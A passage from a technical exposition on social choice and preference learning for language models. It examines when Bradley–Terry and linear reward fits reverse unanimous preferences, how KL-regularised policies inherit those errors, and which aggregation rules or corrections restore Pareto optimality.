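The Borda argument assumes equal numbers of comparisons and can fail when sampling is uneven, as an earlier example showed. The theorem of Noothigattu and colleagues allows unequal numbers, but it requires a to have strictly more wins and strictly fewer losses than b against every other response. Even then, it guarantees only that a scores at least as high as b, so the two can tie.

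If voters submit full rankings, a can have more wins than b against a third response x only if some voter ranks x between a and b. The theorem as stated does not cover two responses that all voters rank next to each other, but we can extend the swapping argument to them. If b scored higher than a, swapping their scores would improve the fit to the direct comparisons, because a won most of them. The swap would not worsen the fit to the comparisons with x, as long as a has at least as many wins as b against x and no more losses. For the Bradley–Terry model, we can also rule out a tie, because raising a's score slightly and lowering b's by the same amount would improve the fit.

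### One formula for all responses

A linear reward with two features x₁ and x₂ and weights θ₁ and θ₂ gives a response the score θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. Halpern and colleagues describe one way to build such a reward: remove the final layer of a trained language model, use the output of the remaining layers as features, and fit only the weights. Developers often train the features as well, so the linear case is a simplification.

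Linear rewards cannot produce every ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues give the example of three responses described by a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from 2 down to 0, a negative weight reverses that order, and the other four rankings are impossible. If everyone likes the middle response best, every linear reward violates Pareto optimality.

Ge and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that each voter's ranking comes from some linear reward. A linear reward without violations then exists, because any one voter's reward matches every preference that all voters share. They prove that the usual way of fitting the weights can still fail to find one.

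Their theorem covers any rule that minimises a total of the form

Σ n(y, z) ℓ(r(z) − r(y)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and ℓ is a penalty that depends on how far the rejected response z scores above the preferred response y. The Bradley–Terry loss uses ℓ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). The theorem requires that some value of ℓ be lower than ℓ(0), since otherwise giving every response the same score would be optimal. It also requires ℓ to be either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Every such rule violates Pareto optimality on some profile, and also violates pairwise majority consistency.

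### A worked example

Ge and colleagues prove the theorem with six responses, which form three pairs of near-copies. In the following version, ε is a small positive number:

- a = (2, 1) and a′ = (2 − ε, 1)
- b = (1, 1) and b′ = (1 − ε, 1)
- c = (0, 0) and c′ = (−ε, 2ε)

Two of the three voters have weights (1, 1) and rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The third has weights (−1, 0) and ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The only preference all three share is c′ over c.

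To find the fitted weights, start with a, b and c alone. Two-thirds of the voters rank them in that order and one-third in the reverse order. The loss is smallest when the scores are evenly spaced, with a gap t between neighbours. Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 4/3,

so t is about 0.468. The model then predicts 61% support for a over b and for b over c, and 72% for a over c. The actual figure is 67% in all three cases.

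These scores determine the weights. Since a and b differ by 1 in the first feature and are equal in the second, the first weight must be 0.468. The score of b, which is the sum of the two weights, must also be 0.468, so the second weight is 0.

We now add the copies. If ε were zero, each of the three comparisons would appear four times, and comparing a response with its own copy would add the same amount to the loss whatever the weights. The best weights would therefore still be (0.468, 0). For a small positive ε, the best weights must be close to these.

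The score of c is always 0, and the score of c′ is

−εθ₁ + 2εθ₂ = ε(2θ₂ − θ₁).

So c′ ranks above c only if the second weight is more than half the first. When the weights are near (0.468, 0), the second is far less than half the first, so the fitted reward ranks c above c′.

Solving the equations in full gives a reversal for ε below about 0.071. To a first approximation, the fitted weights are (0.468 − 1.18ε, 2.29ε), which would put the limit at about 0.081. At ε = 0.05, the fitted weights are about (0.405, 0.129) and the scores are as follows.

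| Response | Features | Score for voters 1 and 2 | Score for voter 3 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.939 |
| a′ | (1.95, 1) | 2.95 | −1.95 | 0.919 |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.534 |
| b′ | (0.95, 1) | 1.95 | −0.95 | 0.514 |
| c′ | (−0.05, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.007 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted reward matches the majority on all 14 disputed pairs but reverses the one pair on which all three voters agree. Two of the three voters submitted the same ranking and the fit did not return it, so the example also violates pairwise majority consistency. If each response had its own free score, the fit would have ranked the responses by their Borda scores, which are 7 for c′ and 4 for c.

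The shift of c′ in this example corrects a slip in the printed proof. The proof sets c′ = (−ε, δε) with δ below 1, so a voter with weights (1, 1) gives c′ a score of −(1 − δ)ε and prefers c, which breaks unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains a fixable incorrect value, but do not give the correction. For the Bradley–Terry loss, using 2ε as above is enough. The general proof works if the first two voters instead have weights (1, k) with k greater than 1/δ. For small ε, these voters can still have their intended ranking, and the rest of the argument uses only that ranking.

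### Why the fit neglects the pair

Each comparison pulls on the weights by an amount equal to

(actual share of votes − predicted share) × (difference in features).

In the example with ε = 0.05, the model predicts that 49.8% of voters prefer c′ to c, although all of them do. The error is about 50 percentage points, but the feature difference is small, (−0.05, 0.1), so the pull is about (−0.025, 0.050). For a against c, the error is about 5 points, but the feature difference is (2, 1), so the pull is about (−0.104, −0.052), roughly twice as strong. The other three comparisons of a or a′ with c or c′ have almost the same feature difference as a against c.

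So a large mistake about a short difference can add less to the loss than a small mistake about a long one. Moving to the nearest weights at which c no longer outranks c′ would raise the total loss by less than 0.01%, which a developer who watched only the loss would hardly notice.

The distance between two answers' lists of features does not measure how much voters care about the difference. Two medical answers could have similar features although one gives the wrong dose.

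A reversal also requires a limit on how large the weights can grow. If all comparisons were unanimous, the fit could keep improving by making every correct gap larger, and would eventually order every pair correctly. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement prevents this. When voters disagree about a pair, the loss contains both log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) and log(1 + eᵈ), where d is the difference in scores, and one of these terms becomes large whenever d is far from zero. If the disputed pairs differ in enough directions, they limit every weight. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, long or frequent comparisons then have the most influence on how the weights are set within that limit.

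An example of theirs shows that the limit alone can cause a violation, even with one voter. Let the voter have weights (0.5, 1), and take three responses:

- u = (1, 0)
- v = (0, 0)
- w = (−0.1, 0.1)

The voter gives u, v and w scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks them u, w, v. Suppose the fitted weights must have length 1, so that θ₁² + θ₂² = 1. Two of the three comparisons involve u, which is far from the others in the direction of the first feature, so the best weights are about (0.998, 0.055). These give w a score of −0.094 and put it below v. Without the limit on length, the fit would recover the voter's ranking. Developers often penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, which has an effect similar to that of the limit.

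Unequal comparison lengths can cause the failure by themselves. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with two features and two groups of voters. The comparisons point equally often in every direction but differ in length, and the Bradley–Terry fit still violates Pareto optimality.

### Four responses and two principles

Another construction by Hollender and Kraiczy produces a violation with four responses instead of six. With two features and three responses that do not lie on a line, a linear reward can produce any differences in score, so the Bradley–Terry fit behaves as if each response had its own score.

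Suppose the first feature measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness. Two voters care only about helpfulness and have weights (1, 0), while a third cares only about harmlessness and has weights (0, 1). The responses are g = (0, 0), g′ = (δ, δ), h = (1.52, −2.04) and k = (1.88, −2.75), where δ is a very small positive number. Everyone prefers g′ to g because it is better on both features. The voters disagree about every other pair.

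If g and g′ coincided, the best free scores would put h about 0.52 points and k about 0.88 points above them. A reward that uses helpfulness alone can't produce this spacing, because h has 81% of k's helpfulness but its score would have to be 59% of k's. The only linear reward that fits has weights close to (−1, −1). When δ is small enough, the best weights stay close to these values, so g′ scores below g.

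The fitted reward therefore penalises both helpfulness and harmlessness, although each voter likes one of them and nobody dislikes either. Negative weights reproduce the vote shares best because of where the three disputed positions happen to lie. The reward predicts the votes on these responses well, but its weights describe anyone's values poorly.

### Polynomials and neural networks

For a fixed set of responses, a more flexible formula than a linear reward can give each response its own score. A polynomial of high enough degree can assign any scores we like to any finite set of distinct points, and the Borda argument then applies. But a reward model of fixed size may have to fit any number of responses.

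Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for every fixed degree, there is a set of responses for which the best-fitting polynomial reward violates Pareto optimality. They assume that the penalty ℓ is strictly convex, bounded below, and differentiable with a positive slope at zero, conditions that the Bradley–Terry loss meets. Two features and three voters suffice, and for degree d the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a linear reward, eight for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10. The same examples violate pairwise majority consistency.

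The proof generalises the example with four responses:

1. Start with two responses at the same point, and calculate the best free scores for the whole set.
2. Place the other responses on d parallel lines, d + 1 on each, so that the simple reward −x₁ − x₂ gives exactly those scores.
3. Show that no other polynomial of degree d or less does so. If there were another, the difference between the two would be zero at d + 1 points on each line. A polynomial of degree d that is zero at d + 1 points on a line is zero along the whole line. If it is zero along d parallel lines, it can be zero at a point off those lines only if it is zero everywhere. The two coincident responses supply that extra point.
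4. Move one of the coincident responses slightly, so that both of its features improve. All voters now prefer it to the other, but the best polynomial is still close to −x₁ − x₂ and scores it lower.

Adding terms to the polynomial does not help here, because the same simple formula fits the responses best whatever degree is permitted.

Neural networks are closer to real reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative results with zero. With two features, the network's graph is a surface made of flat pieces, and each unit adds at most one straight fold. If many responses lie on each piece, the best free scores determine how the surface slopes near the pair in question. In their proof, Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case where it slopes against the voters' shared preference.

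For every width of two or more units, there is a finite bound on the network's parameters for which Pareto optimality fails. The number of responses grows roughly as the cube of the width, from 27 for two units to 1,683 for ten. The theorem does not cover every finite bound, or networks with unbounded parameters.

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to networks of any fixed depth and width, and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, again with bounded parameters, but nobody has proved this. The theorems all concern specially constructed cases, so they show that a developer cannot count on the fit to respect unanimity, but they don't show that violations are common. In real data, the linear fit that Nasipuri and colleagues tested did reverse some unanimous pairs.

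### Rules that use only majority directions

Disagreement within a pair limits the weights, so we might remove that disagreement by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already do this because their developers regard the minority answers as noise. If each response's score can be set independently, fitting then produces the Copeland ranking, which satisfies Pareto optimality.

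Ge and colleagues show that fitting a linear reward to the majority's preferences restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. No linear rule that uses only which response wins each pairwise vote can satisfy Pareto optimality, whether it chooses the weights by minimising a loss or by any other method.

Their proof uses four features and nine responses:

- p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ each have a 1 in one feature and 0 in the others.
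- n₁, n₂, n₃ and n₄ are their opposites, with −1 in place of 1.
- s has 1/5 in every feature.

No linear reward that gives a strict ranking can put s first. The score of s is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight. One of the other responses scores exactly the largest absolute weight, so it ranks above s.

In each of two profiles of five voters, every voter places the four n responses at the bottom, in the reverse of the order in which that voter ranks the corresponding p responses.

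| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | p₂, s, p₁, p₃, p₄ | p₁, s, p₂, p₃, p₄ |
| Voter 2 | p₃, s, p₁, p₂, p₄ | p₁, s, p₂, p₃, p₄ |
| Voter 3 | p₃, s, p₂, p₄, p₁ | p₂, s, p₄, p₁, p₃ |
| Voter 4 | p₄, s, p₁, p₂, p₃ | p₂, s, p₄, p₁, p₃ |
| Voter 5 | p₄, s, p₁, p₂, p₃ | p₃, s, p₄, p₁, p₂ |

Each pairwise vote has the same winner in both profiles. For example, p₁ beats p₂ by three votes to two in both. A rule that uses only the winners must therefore return the same ranking for both profiles. But everyone prefers s to p₁ in the first profile and s to p₄ in the second.

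The rule violates Pareto optimality on the first profile if it places p₁ above s, and on the second if it places p₄ above s. Ge and colleagues give further profiles with the same winners for p₂ and p₃. If the rule places any of the n responses above s, it violates Pareto optimality on the profile for that response, because all voters there rank s higher.

The rule fails because it does not distinguish a vote of three to two from a vote of five to nothing. When any ranking is possible, this loss of information does no harm, because the rule can put s first, as Copeland does, and that is right for all the profiles. But a linear rule has to place some response above s, and the winner of each vote is not enough to determine which responses at least one voter prefers to s.

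### The linear Kemeny rule

The linear Kemeny rule considers only the rankings that a linear reward can produce and chooses the one with the least total disagreement. Neither of the previous results applies to it. The rule depends on the size of each majority, and its penalty is not convex because every reversed pair adds the same amount, however far apart the scores are.

As mentioned earlier, it fails too. Ge and colleagues prove this with seven features, 20 responses and six voters. The responses form seven sets:

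- Responses 1 and 2 depend on the first and second features. Response 1 ranks above response 2 if θ₁ is greater than θ₂.
- Responses 3, 4 and 5 do the same for θ₂ and θ₃. Response 4 is the average of the other two, so a linear reward either ranks them 3, 4, 5 or reverses all three pairs.
- Five more sets of three compare θ₃ with θ₄, and so on, up to θ₇ with θ₁.

The feature values fall by a factor of ten from each set to the next, so all the voters agree on the order of the sets. They also all prefer response 1 to response 2. Each voter reverses exactly one of the six sets of three, and no two voters reverse the same one.

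Any linear reward must reverse at least one of the seven sets, because putting them all in their usual order would require θ₁ > θ₂ > … > θ₇ > θ₁, which is impossible.

- **Reversing responses 1 and 2** causes six disagreements, one for each voter. In each of the six other sets, the one voter who reversed it disagrees about three pairs, which adds 18. The total is 24.
- **Reversing a set of three** puts the ranking in conflict with five voters on three pairs, which makes 15 disagreements. The other five sets of three add 15 more, for a total of 30.

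The linear Kemeny rule therefore ranks response 2 above response 1, even though every voter ranks response 1 first among all 20 responses. Swapping the two would remove six disagreements, and the proof for the ordinary Kemeny rule relies on this kind of swap. But no linear reward can produce the resulting ranking, so the linear rule cannot choose it.

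## Testing unseen responses and the trained model's behaviour

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so checking the labelled pairs covers only a few of the pairs that matter. Checking the rewards also does not show how often the trained language model gives each response.

### Pareto optimality over all directions

When the voters and the reward are all linear, a comparison between two responses depends only on x, the second response's features minus the first's. A voter with weights v prefers the second response when v·x, the sum of x's entries weighted by v, is positive. We can therefore speak of a voter preferring a direction.

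Hollender and Kraiczy use this to extend Pareto optimality beyond the labelled pairs. Given voters with weights v₁, …, vₙ, they call the reward weights θ Pareto optimal over the whole feature space if the following holds for every direction x:

If vᵢ·x > 0 for every voter i, then θ·x > 0.

We cannot check infinitely many directions one at a time, but we can check θ itself. As long as the voters agree on at least one direction, θ passes exactly when it is not zero and

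θ = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ, where no λᵢ is negative.

Such weights pass because θ·x is positive for every direction x that all voters prefer. This product is the sum of the terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x). None of them is negative, and at least one is positive because θ is not zero.

For the converse, zero weights fail because they tie all responses. If θ is not zero and has no such form, then by Farkas's lemma, a standard result, there is a direction y with θ·y < 0 and vᵢ·y ≥ 0 for every voter. Some voters may be indifferent about y, so we add a small amount of a direction that every voter strictly prefers. Every voter then strictly prefers the new direction, and its reward stays negative if the amount added is small enough.

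The condition has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities. The length of each voter's weight vector vᵢ doesn't matter, since doubling it only halves λᵢ. If the voters agree on no direction, for example because two of them have exactly opposite weights, every reward passes.

We can apply the test to the weights (0.468, 0), which the previous section fitted to the responses a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The voters' weights were (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Only the first of these has a non-zero second entry, so its λ would have to be 0. The other λ would then have to be −0.468, and the reward fails. The direction (−1, 2) confirms this:

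- Voters with weights (1, 1) give it −1 + 2 = 1.
- The voter with weights (−1, 0) gives it 1.
- The reward gives it −0.468.

Checking the labelled pairs could not have found this failure, because the voters disagree about all three pairs of a, b and c. But they agree on every direction that lowers the first feature and raises the second by more, and the reward reverses their preference in all of these directions. If new pairs of responses differed in every direction equally often, the voters would agree on a quarter of the pairs, and the reward would order all of these wrongly.

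Adding the near-copies with ε = 0.05 changed the fitted weights to about (0.405, 0.129). These still reverse about 61% of the directions on which the voters agree, but the weights (1, 2) pass the test because they equal 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (−1, 0).

For a smooth nonlinear reward, we can apply the same test to its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. If the gradient at some response is neither zero nor a non-negative combination of the voters' weights, some small change that every voter prefers will lower the score. We can calculate the gradient at many responses but not all, so this test can find violations but cannot rule them out.

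### When the voters' weights are uncertain

In practice we have to estimate the voters' weights from their answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has their own linear weights and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. They apply this approach to real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses.

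To run the test, we need to know which types of voter exist, but not who they are. One comparison per annotator isn't enough to identify the types, because an indifferent population and one split between two opposing camps can give the same answers. Halpern and colleagues report that in some linear models, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types. If we overlook a type, the test becomes too strict, because each additional type allows more combinations.

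We can sometimes find a violation without estimating any weights. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a linear voter who prefers two directions also prefers every non-negative combination of them. Suppose one voter has preferred the directions (1, 0) and (−2, 3), and another has preferred (−1, 0) and (−1, 4). They have never answered the same question, but

(−1, 2) = ⅓(1, 0) + ⅔(−2, 3) = ½(−1, 0) + ½(−1, 4).

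So both voters prefer the direction (−1, 2), but the reward (0.468, 0) decreases in that direction. With more voters and features, linear programming can search for such directions. The method assumes that the answers contain no mistakes, so the questions that lead to a violation are worth repeating.

If we do estimate the weights, we should test the reward against the whole range of plausible values. With two features, we can describe weights by their angle from the first axis. The weights (1, 1) are at 45° and (−1, 0) at 180°, so a reward passes if its angle is between these two. If each estimate could be wrong by up to 10°, the results are as follows:

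- A reward between 55° and 170° certainly passes.
- A reward outside the range from 35° to 190° certainly fails. This includes (0.468, 0), which is at 0°.
- For any other reward, we need more comparisons.

If the estimates could be wrong by 22.5° or more, the two kinds of voter might be exact opposites, and we could not be sure that any reward fails.

The exact test becomes too strict when there are many more features than voters. Suppose two voters have weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the reward has weights (1, 1, −0.1). Neither voter cares about the third feature, so no combination of their weights can produce the −0.1, and the reward fails the test. For example, it reverses the direction (0.02, 0.02, 1), which both voters slightly prefer. A real reward model may have thousands of features, and small errors of this kind are almost certain.

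The reward can reverse a unanimous preference only if at least one voter's lead is at most e/Λ times the length of the difference between the two responses. Here e is the distance between θ and the nearest non-negative combination of the voters' weights, and Λ is the sum of the coefficients λᵢ in that combination. In the example, e is 0.1 and Λ is 2, so at least one voter's lead must be at most 0.05 times that length.

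Before acting on a failure, we should find or write two actual responses that differ in roughly the direction where the failure occurs, and ask the voters to compare them. There may be no such responses, and real voters' preferences may not be linear.

### From the reward to the policy

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. Developers usually train the policy to earn a high reward without moving too far from the base model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. In Halpern and colleagues' notation, the aim is to maximise

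expected reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the new policy, π_base is the base model's policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A larger β makes the penalty weaker. If training finds the exact optimum, π(y) is proportional to π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)), so for any two responses y and y′

π(y) / π(y′) = [π_base(y) / π_base(y′)] × exp(β(r(y) − r(y′))).

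A reward model can therefore rank two responses correctly while the policy still gives the worse one more often. Suppose everyone prefers y to y′, and the reward for y is 0.5 higher. The base model gives y with probability 0.02 and y′ with probability 0.10, and β is 1. Training multiplies the ratio of y's probability to y′'s by e^0.5, or about 1.65, which raises it from 0.2 to 0.33. The worse response was five times as likely as the better one before training and is still about three times as likely afterwards.

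Taking logarithms shows what has happened. The policy ranks responses by

r(y) + (1/β) log π_base(y),

so the base model's habits count alongside the voters' preferences, and they can outweigh a preference that all the voters share.

An ideal reward would prevent this. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that if the reward matched the true vote on a pair exactly, a unanimous vote would produce an infinite gap between the two responses' rewards, and training would eliminate the worse response. But a reward fitted to several responses at once often has a finite gap. In the earlier example with three voters and four candidates, B led D by only 1.06 points although everyone preferred B. Even with that lead, y′ would still be about 1.7 times as likely as y.

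With a gap of 0.5, the better response becomes more likely than the other only if β is above 3.2. Raising β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, as Halpern and colleagues warn. In the six-response example, the fitted reward placed c above c′ by about 0.007 points, although every voter preferred c′. If the base model gives both equally often, this mistake hardly matters when β is 1, but when β is 100 the policy gives c about twice as often as c′.

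### Relative and absolute tests of a policy

We can test a policy relative to the base model or on its own.

- **Relative test:** if everyone prefers y to y′, training must multiply the probability of y by more than it multiplies the probability of y′.
- **Absolute test:** if everyone prefers y to y′, the policy must give y at least as much probability as y′. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define Pareto efficiency this way.

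The policy in the example passes the relative test but fails the absolute one. If all other responses have the same reward as y′, the better response rises from 2% to about 3.3%, and the worse one falls from 10% to about 9.9%.

Under exact training, the relative test gives the same result as testing the reward, because the policy raises the probability of y by a larger factor than that of y′ exactly when r(y) is greater than r(y′). It is the right test for whether the reward caused a problem. The absolute test concerns what users will see, and a policy can fail it because of the base model alone.

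The absolute test is also lenient in that it allows ties. A policy that chose among all responses with equal probability would pass, even though its choices don't depend on the voters' preferences. A policy trained without any penalty on a reward with a free score for each response would also pass, because it always gives the response with the highest Borda score, leaving all the others tied at a probability of zero.

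Chen and colleagues measured how often language models give the preferred response in a pair at least as much probability as the other. On one dataset, four models of about 7 billion parameters did so for only 40% to 42% of pairs, even after training on human preferences. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically have achieved 93% to 99%. They attribute most of the shortfall to the training method, which seldom corrected pairs that the base model had in the wrong order. The labels record majority preferences, so the results don't measure Pareto violations, but they show that we cannot infer how a policy orders responses from its training objective.

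Length complicates the absolute test. If each additional word has an average probability of one half, ten more words make a response about a thousand times less likely, yet people often prefer the longer response. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the models' scores rose to 53% or 54%. But length-adjusted probability does not determine which responses a model generates, so it is unclear what the adjusted scores mean for users. A better test is often to sort many generated responses by what they recommend and compare how common each recommendation is. Kim and colleagues did something similar in one experiment, using a language model to sort responses by the group of users they suited.

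### When everyone would prefer a different lottery

A policy chooses responses at random, so it can have the same flaw as the earlier lottery between two friends' favourite restaurants, when both would rather have had pizza. Suppose two voters have these utilities:

| Response | Voter 1 | Voter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 1 |
| u | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The voters rank the responses in opposite orders, so no pair is unanimous and every policy passes both the relative and the absolute test. But an even mix of s and t gives each voter an expected utility of only 0.5, compared with 0.6 if the model always gave u.

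Economists call a lottery efficient if no other lottery is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. When we know only the voters' rankings, there are several ways to define "better". Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, compare three versions of efficiency:

- **Ex post efficiency** requires a probability of zero for any response that everyone ranks below some other response.
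- **Stochastic-dominance efficiency** counts a lottery as better for a voter only if it has a higher expected utility for all utilities that fit the voter's ranking.
- **Pairwise-comparison efficiency** counts a lottery as better for a voter if a response drawn from it is more likely to beat a response drawn from the other lottery than to lose to it.

Ex post efficiency is stricter than the absolute test, and a policy trained with a penalty can almost never achieve it. The penalty leaves some probability on every response the base model might give, including responses that everyone ranks below some other response.

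A lottery can be ex post efficient even when the rankings alone show that everyone would prefer a different one. Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice*, give an example with three voters and six options, relabelled here:

- Voter 1: a, d, b, e, c, f
- Voter 2: b, f, c, d, a, e
- Voter 3: c, e, a, f, b, d

For every pair of options, the voters disagree about which is better. But an equal lottery over d, e and f gives each voter their second, fourth or sixth choice, while an equal lottery over a, b and c gives them their first, third or fifth. Every voter is better off with the lottery over a, b and c, whatever their utilities.

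The even mix of s and t is efficient in all three senses, so these tests do not detect the problem with it. Echenique and colleagues cite a theorem by Gabriel Carroll that explains why it passes the stochastic-dominance test. A lottery passes exactly when some set of utilities consistent with the rankings gives every response in the lottery the highest total utility. The even mix meets this condition because, if u were worth only 0.4 to each voter, s and t would each have a total of 1 and u a total of 0.8. The mix passes even if the voters' real utilities are different.

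### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in a majority vote, on average. More precisely, let g(y, z) be the number of voters who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. If we draw y from a maximal lottery and z from any other lottery, the average of g(y, z) is never negative. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), linear programming can find maximal lotteries efficiently, and only a negligible share of profiles have more than one. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy against competing policies, leads to a maximal lottery if the set of responses is finite and there is no penalty for diverging from the base model.

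A maximal lottery never includes a response y′ that every voter ranks below another response y. Any voter who prefers y′ to some third response also prefers y to it, so y does at least as well as y′ against every response, and y beats y′ unanimously. If a lottery included y′, moving the probability of y′ to y would therefore produce a lottery that beats it.

| Test | Maximal lotteries | Random dictatorship |
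|---|---|---|
| Absolute test | pass | pass |
| Ex post efficiency | pass | pass |
| Stochastic-dominance efficiency | pass | pass |
| Pairwise-comparison efficiency | pass | can fail |
| Efficiency for the voters' actual utilities | can fail | can fail |

The table assumes rankings without ties, and random dictatorship here returns only the chosen voter's favourite response. Brandt and colleagues give an example in which it fails the pairwise-comparison test. Three voters rank the options a, b, c, a fourth ranks them b, a, c, and a fifth ranks them c, a, b. Random dictatorship chooses a 60% of the time, and b and c 20% each. Always choosing a, as the maximal lottery does, would be better for the first three voters and, by the pairwise measure, equally good for the other two.

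Maximal lotteries also pass the relative test if we allow ties, because a response that everyone ranks below another gets zero probability, however likely it was under the base model.

For the two voters with opposite rankings, every majority vote is a tie, so every lottery is maximal, including the bad mix of s and t. But maximal lotteries can fail the last test even without ties. Suppose three voters rank four responses a > b > d > c, b > c > d > a, and c > a > d > b. The only maximal lottery gives a, b and c a probability of 1/3 each. If each voter's utilities are 1, 0.65, 0.6 and 0 from first choice to last, this lottery gives every voter an expected utility of 0.55, while d would give each of them 0.6.

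A rule that uses only rankings and treats all voters alike and all responses alike cannot avoid such failures. In the two-voter example, such a rule must give s and t the same probability, q, and give u the remaining probability. Each voter's expected utility is then 0.6 − 0.2q, so the only efficient choice is to always give u. If u were worth 0.4 to each voter instead of 0.6, the expected utility would be 0.4 + 0.2q, and the only efficient choice would be to never give u. The rankings are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same probabilities in both and is therefore inefficient in at least one.

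## Ways to restore the property, and what each costs

A developer whose linear reward function reverses unanimous preferences can choose the weights by a different rule, correct the scores of individual responses, change which comparisons people make, or describe the responses with more features. Each of these can restore Pareto optimality among the responses people have compared, but only changing the comparisons can extend it to all other responses, and that requires strong assumptions.

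### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that keeps every unanimous pair in order and otherwise follows the Copeland ranking where a linear reward permits. They call it leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It fills the collective ranking from the top:

1. List the unanimous pairs and count each response's majority wins.
2. Go through the responses from most wins to fewest. Give first place to the first one that some linear reward can rank first without reversing or tying a unanimous pair.
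3. Keep that choice fixed and fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses. Continue to last place.

A linear program tests whether a response can take a place. It searches for weights θ such that

θ·x(a) ≥ θ·x(b) + 1

whenever a has to rank above b, where x(a) stands for the features of a. The 1 rules out ties. It does not rule out any strict ranking, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number widens every gap to at least 1.

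In the first profile of the earlier example with nine responses, s has eight majority wins, but no linear reward can rank it first. p₁ and p₂ have the next most wins, with six each. Everyone prefers s to p₁, so p₁ cannot come first either. p₂ can come first, followed by s, p₁, p₃ and p₄, because voter 1's ranking has that order. If we break ties by number, the rule returns voter 1's ranking. In the second profile, the majority wins are the same, but everyone prefers s to p₄ rather than to p₁. The rule then puts p₁ first and returns the ranking that voters 1 and 2 share.

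Ge and colleagues prove that the rule also satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can produce the majority's ranking. If more than half the voters rank a response first, the rule ranks it first too. A response that the rule ranks first stays first when a voter moves it up in their own ranking. The rule can be computed from just the unanimous pairs and the winner of each pairwise vote, without complete rankings.

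The rule requires at least one linear reward that keeps all the unanimous pairs in order. The assumption that every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward guarantees this, though one such voter would be enough. But linear rankings are rare: with two features and ten responses, linear rewards can produce at most 90 of the 3.6 million rankings without ties. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that checking the assumption requires complete rankings from the voters. If no suitable reward exists, the rule cannot choose even a first-place response and returns nothing.

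Restoring Pareto optimality can also mean losing separability, the condition that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, they also produce it together. Consider an example in which seven responses are ranked by their number of majority wins. Among five voters, a has five wins and b has four. Among three other voters, a has six and b has five. Both groups produce the same ranking, with a first and b second. When the groups are combined, however, b has six wins and a has five, because the second group's votes turn b's narrow losses to two other responses into wins. A developer who adds a new batch of annotators could therefore see the ranking change even though the new batch on its own produces the old ranking. The linear Kemeny rule is separable but violates Pareto optimality, and Ge and colleagues show that forcing it to respect unanimous pairs makes it lose separability.

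The guarantee also covers only the responses in the data. Suppose the three voters from the six-response example compare only a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). The majority ranks the responses a, b, c, and any weights with θ₁ ≥ 1 and θ₁ + θ₂ ≥ 1 satisfy the linear program. The weights (1, 0) meet both conditions, but they would rank c above c′ = (−0.05, 0.1), even though all three voters prefer c′ to c.

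Ge and colleagues describe "subject to Pareto" as a tool that can be added to other rules. A developer could add it to the Bradley–Terry loss by minimising the loss only over weights that keep each unanimous pair in order by a small margin. That takes one convex optimisation, while leximax Copeland takes up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs for m responses, or about two million for 2,000 responses. In the six-response example, the constraint would barely raise the loss. But the constrained fit does not guarantee majority consistency, and it still requires that some linear reward keep every unanimous pair in order.

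### Correcting the scores of individual responses

Nasipuri and colleagues drop that last requirement by adding a separate correction e(y) to the linear score of each response y:

r(y) = θ·x(y) + e(y).

With large enough corrections, any ranking is possible, so they look for the smallest ones that work. Their program minimises the total size of the corrections, Σ |e(y)|, subject to two conditions:

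- r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every required pair, where η is a small positive margin.
- Every weight lies between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the linear part.

The required pairs are the majority's preferences, including the unanimous ones. If these form a cycle, the method sorts the responses by number of majority losses and drops each preference that goes against this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, for the same reason that the Copeland rule never reverses one.

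In the earlier example, three responses a, b and c have feature values 0, 1 and 2. If everyone ranks them b, c, a, no linear reward can produce that ranking. The program sets the weight to 0.5η and adds 1.5η to the score of b, so a, b and c score 0, 2η and η. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto would have returned nothing here.

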